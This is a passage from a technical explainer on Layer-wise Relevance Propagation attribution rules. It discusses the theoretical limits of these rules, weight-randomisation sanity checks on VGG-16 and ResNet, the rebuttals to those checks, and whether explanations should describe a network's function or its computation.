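Strictly, the result from Bilodeau and colleagues doesn't seem to apply to any of the common LRP rules. They define an attribution as a function of the model's input-output behaviour, the baseline and the input. The equal split falls outside this definition because it depends on how the network groups its products. The z⁺-rule falls outside it too, and also fails the linearity condition, because it gave 0.99 to x₂ in the network whose output was x₁.

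The basic rule on ReLU networks does depend only on the function, but it cannot meet all the remaining conditions at once. Without biases, it is complete for a zero baseline, but scaling the input then scales the output, so a model with one input cannot change direction between 0 and 1 as model B does. With biases, the class of models is rich enough, but the rule is no longer complete. Applied to model B, it gives the input −1 and the biases +2. The input's negative score correctly indicates that the output falls, but the rule can assign it only because the biases receive the rest of the relevance.

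LRP can still mislead in the way the theorem describes. If a rule assigns all of model B's relevance to its single input, the score must be 1, the same as for model A. Freezing a denominator can have a similar effect. In the earlier RMSNorm example, it gave x₂ a score of +1.131, even though a small increase in x₂ lowered the output. Such a score may be a fair share of the present output, but it isn't a reliable guide to what a small change would do.

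### Explanations that barely depend on the weights

A network's weights contain what it has learned, so an explanation of its predictions should change if someone replaces the weights with random numbers. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) turned this idea into a test that randomises the weights, either one layer at a time or cumulatively from the last layer down, and compares the new heatmap with the original.

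*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) found that several LRP rules produce heatmaps that depend little on the weights of a network's later layers. On the image network VGG-16, heatmaps from the z⁺-rule stayed almost identical even after the last layers and some of the convolutional layers below them were randomised. This happens because the z⁺-rule repeatedly multiplies matrices without negative entries, as described earlier. The αβ-rule with α = 2 and β = 1 had the same problem. Heatmaps from the basic rule and DeepLIFT did change when the weights were randomised.

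Checking conservation does not reveal this failure. The fractions in the z⁺-rule add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so a random network also gets a perfect conservation ratio.

Using the basic rule in the final layers and the αβ-rule below them helped only partly. On VGG-16, the heatmaps then changed with the weights, but mainly in the brightness of each region, not the details highlighted. On ResNet-50, the problem remained. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of VGG-16 and found that heatmaps from a related method, SplitLRP, kept a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals, although another similarity measure fell to around 0.5.

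A team that includes several of LRP's inventors replied in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022). They accept that explanations should respond to the weights but object to ranking methods by how much their explanations respond. Pure noise would get the best score, since two random heatmaps have nothing in common. Gradients are noisy in deep networks, which gives them an advantage in this test unrelated to their quality. In removal tests on the same kinds of network, LRP clearly outperformed gradients.

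Binder and colleagues also argue that randomising the top layers of a network leaves much of it intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no weights above them can make that surface relevant. Large activations also tend to keep their influence. When one of two equally large groups of neurons is ten times as active as the other, random weights give the less active group the larger positive contribution at most about 3% of the time. In ResNet-34, skip connections carried so much of the signal that the logits before and after randomising a layer were still clearly correlated. LRP's heatmap changed little, and when Binder and colleagues separated out the relevance that had passed through the randomised layer, they found that only this part had changed.

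This is a good argument against using the test to rank methods. It is less convincing as a defence of the z⁺-rule, because Sixt and colleagues also compared explanations of different classes in the same trained network. The z⁺ heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical in a picture containing both a cat and a dog. This comparison didn't involve randomisation, so the objections to randomisation don't apply to it.

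Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) offer a different interpretation in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*. They prove that rules of this type approximately reproduce the input image in a random network with one large hidden layer. They think the heatmaps show which information from the image the network used, rather than scores for parts of the image. If they are right, the z⁺-rule's scores are not shares of the logit, even though they sum to it.

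One proposed repair, from *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), gives up conservation. It computes LRP scores for every class and keeps a pixel's positive score only if no other class gives that pixel a higher score, and a negative score only if no other class gives it a lower one. It sets all other scores to zero, so the remaining scores generally no longer sum to the logit.

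These findings come from image networks and from rules that suppress negative contributions. The same failure is less likely on language models, where CP-LRP and AttnLRP normally use the ε-rule, which keeps negative contributions. Vision transformers explained with the γ-rule more closely resemble the cases that failed, though the recommended values of γ are small.

### Explaining a function or a computation

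Requiring implementation invariance means assuming that an explanation should describe only what a network computes. LRP's defenders can answer that LRP describes how the network computes its output. Two programs may sort a list equally well by different methods, and descriptions of their steps should differ. Dependence on the implementation would then be a strength. For example, Binder and colleagues used LRP to separate the skip connection's contribution from that of the layer beside it, which no method that uses only inputs and outputs could have done.

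This defence works well for relevance inside a network. Researchers can test a claim about an attention head or a neuron by changing that component, and two networks with the same outputs may respond differently to that change. Scores for the inputs are harder to defend this way. Any experiment that changes only the inputs has the same result in both versions of x₁x₂x₃, so it gives no reason to prefer scores of 6, 6 and 12 over 12, 6 and 6.

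The defence also needs a way to tell which details of an implementation matter. Whether a program computes (QKᵀ)V or Q(KᵀV) is usually a decision about speed and does not reflect what the model has learned. LRP researchers already treat some details as irrelevant. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) accepts that implementation invariance is desirable and that LRP violates it, for example when a convolution and a normalisation layer follow each other. Its remedy, canonization, is to rewrite the network in a standard form before explaining it. You and colleagues point out that earlier work on canonization, which dealt with convolutional networks, does not address the product and softmax rules in transformers.
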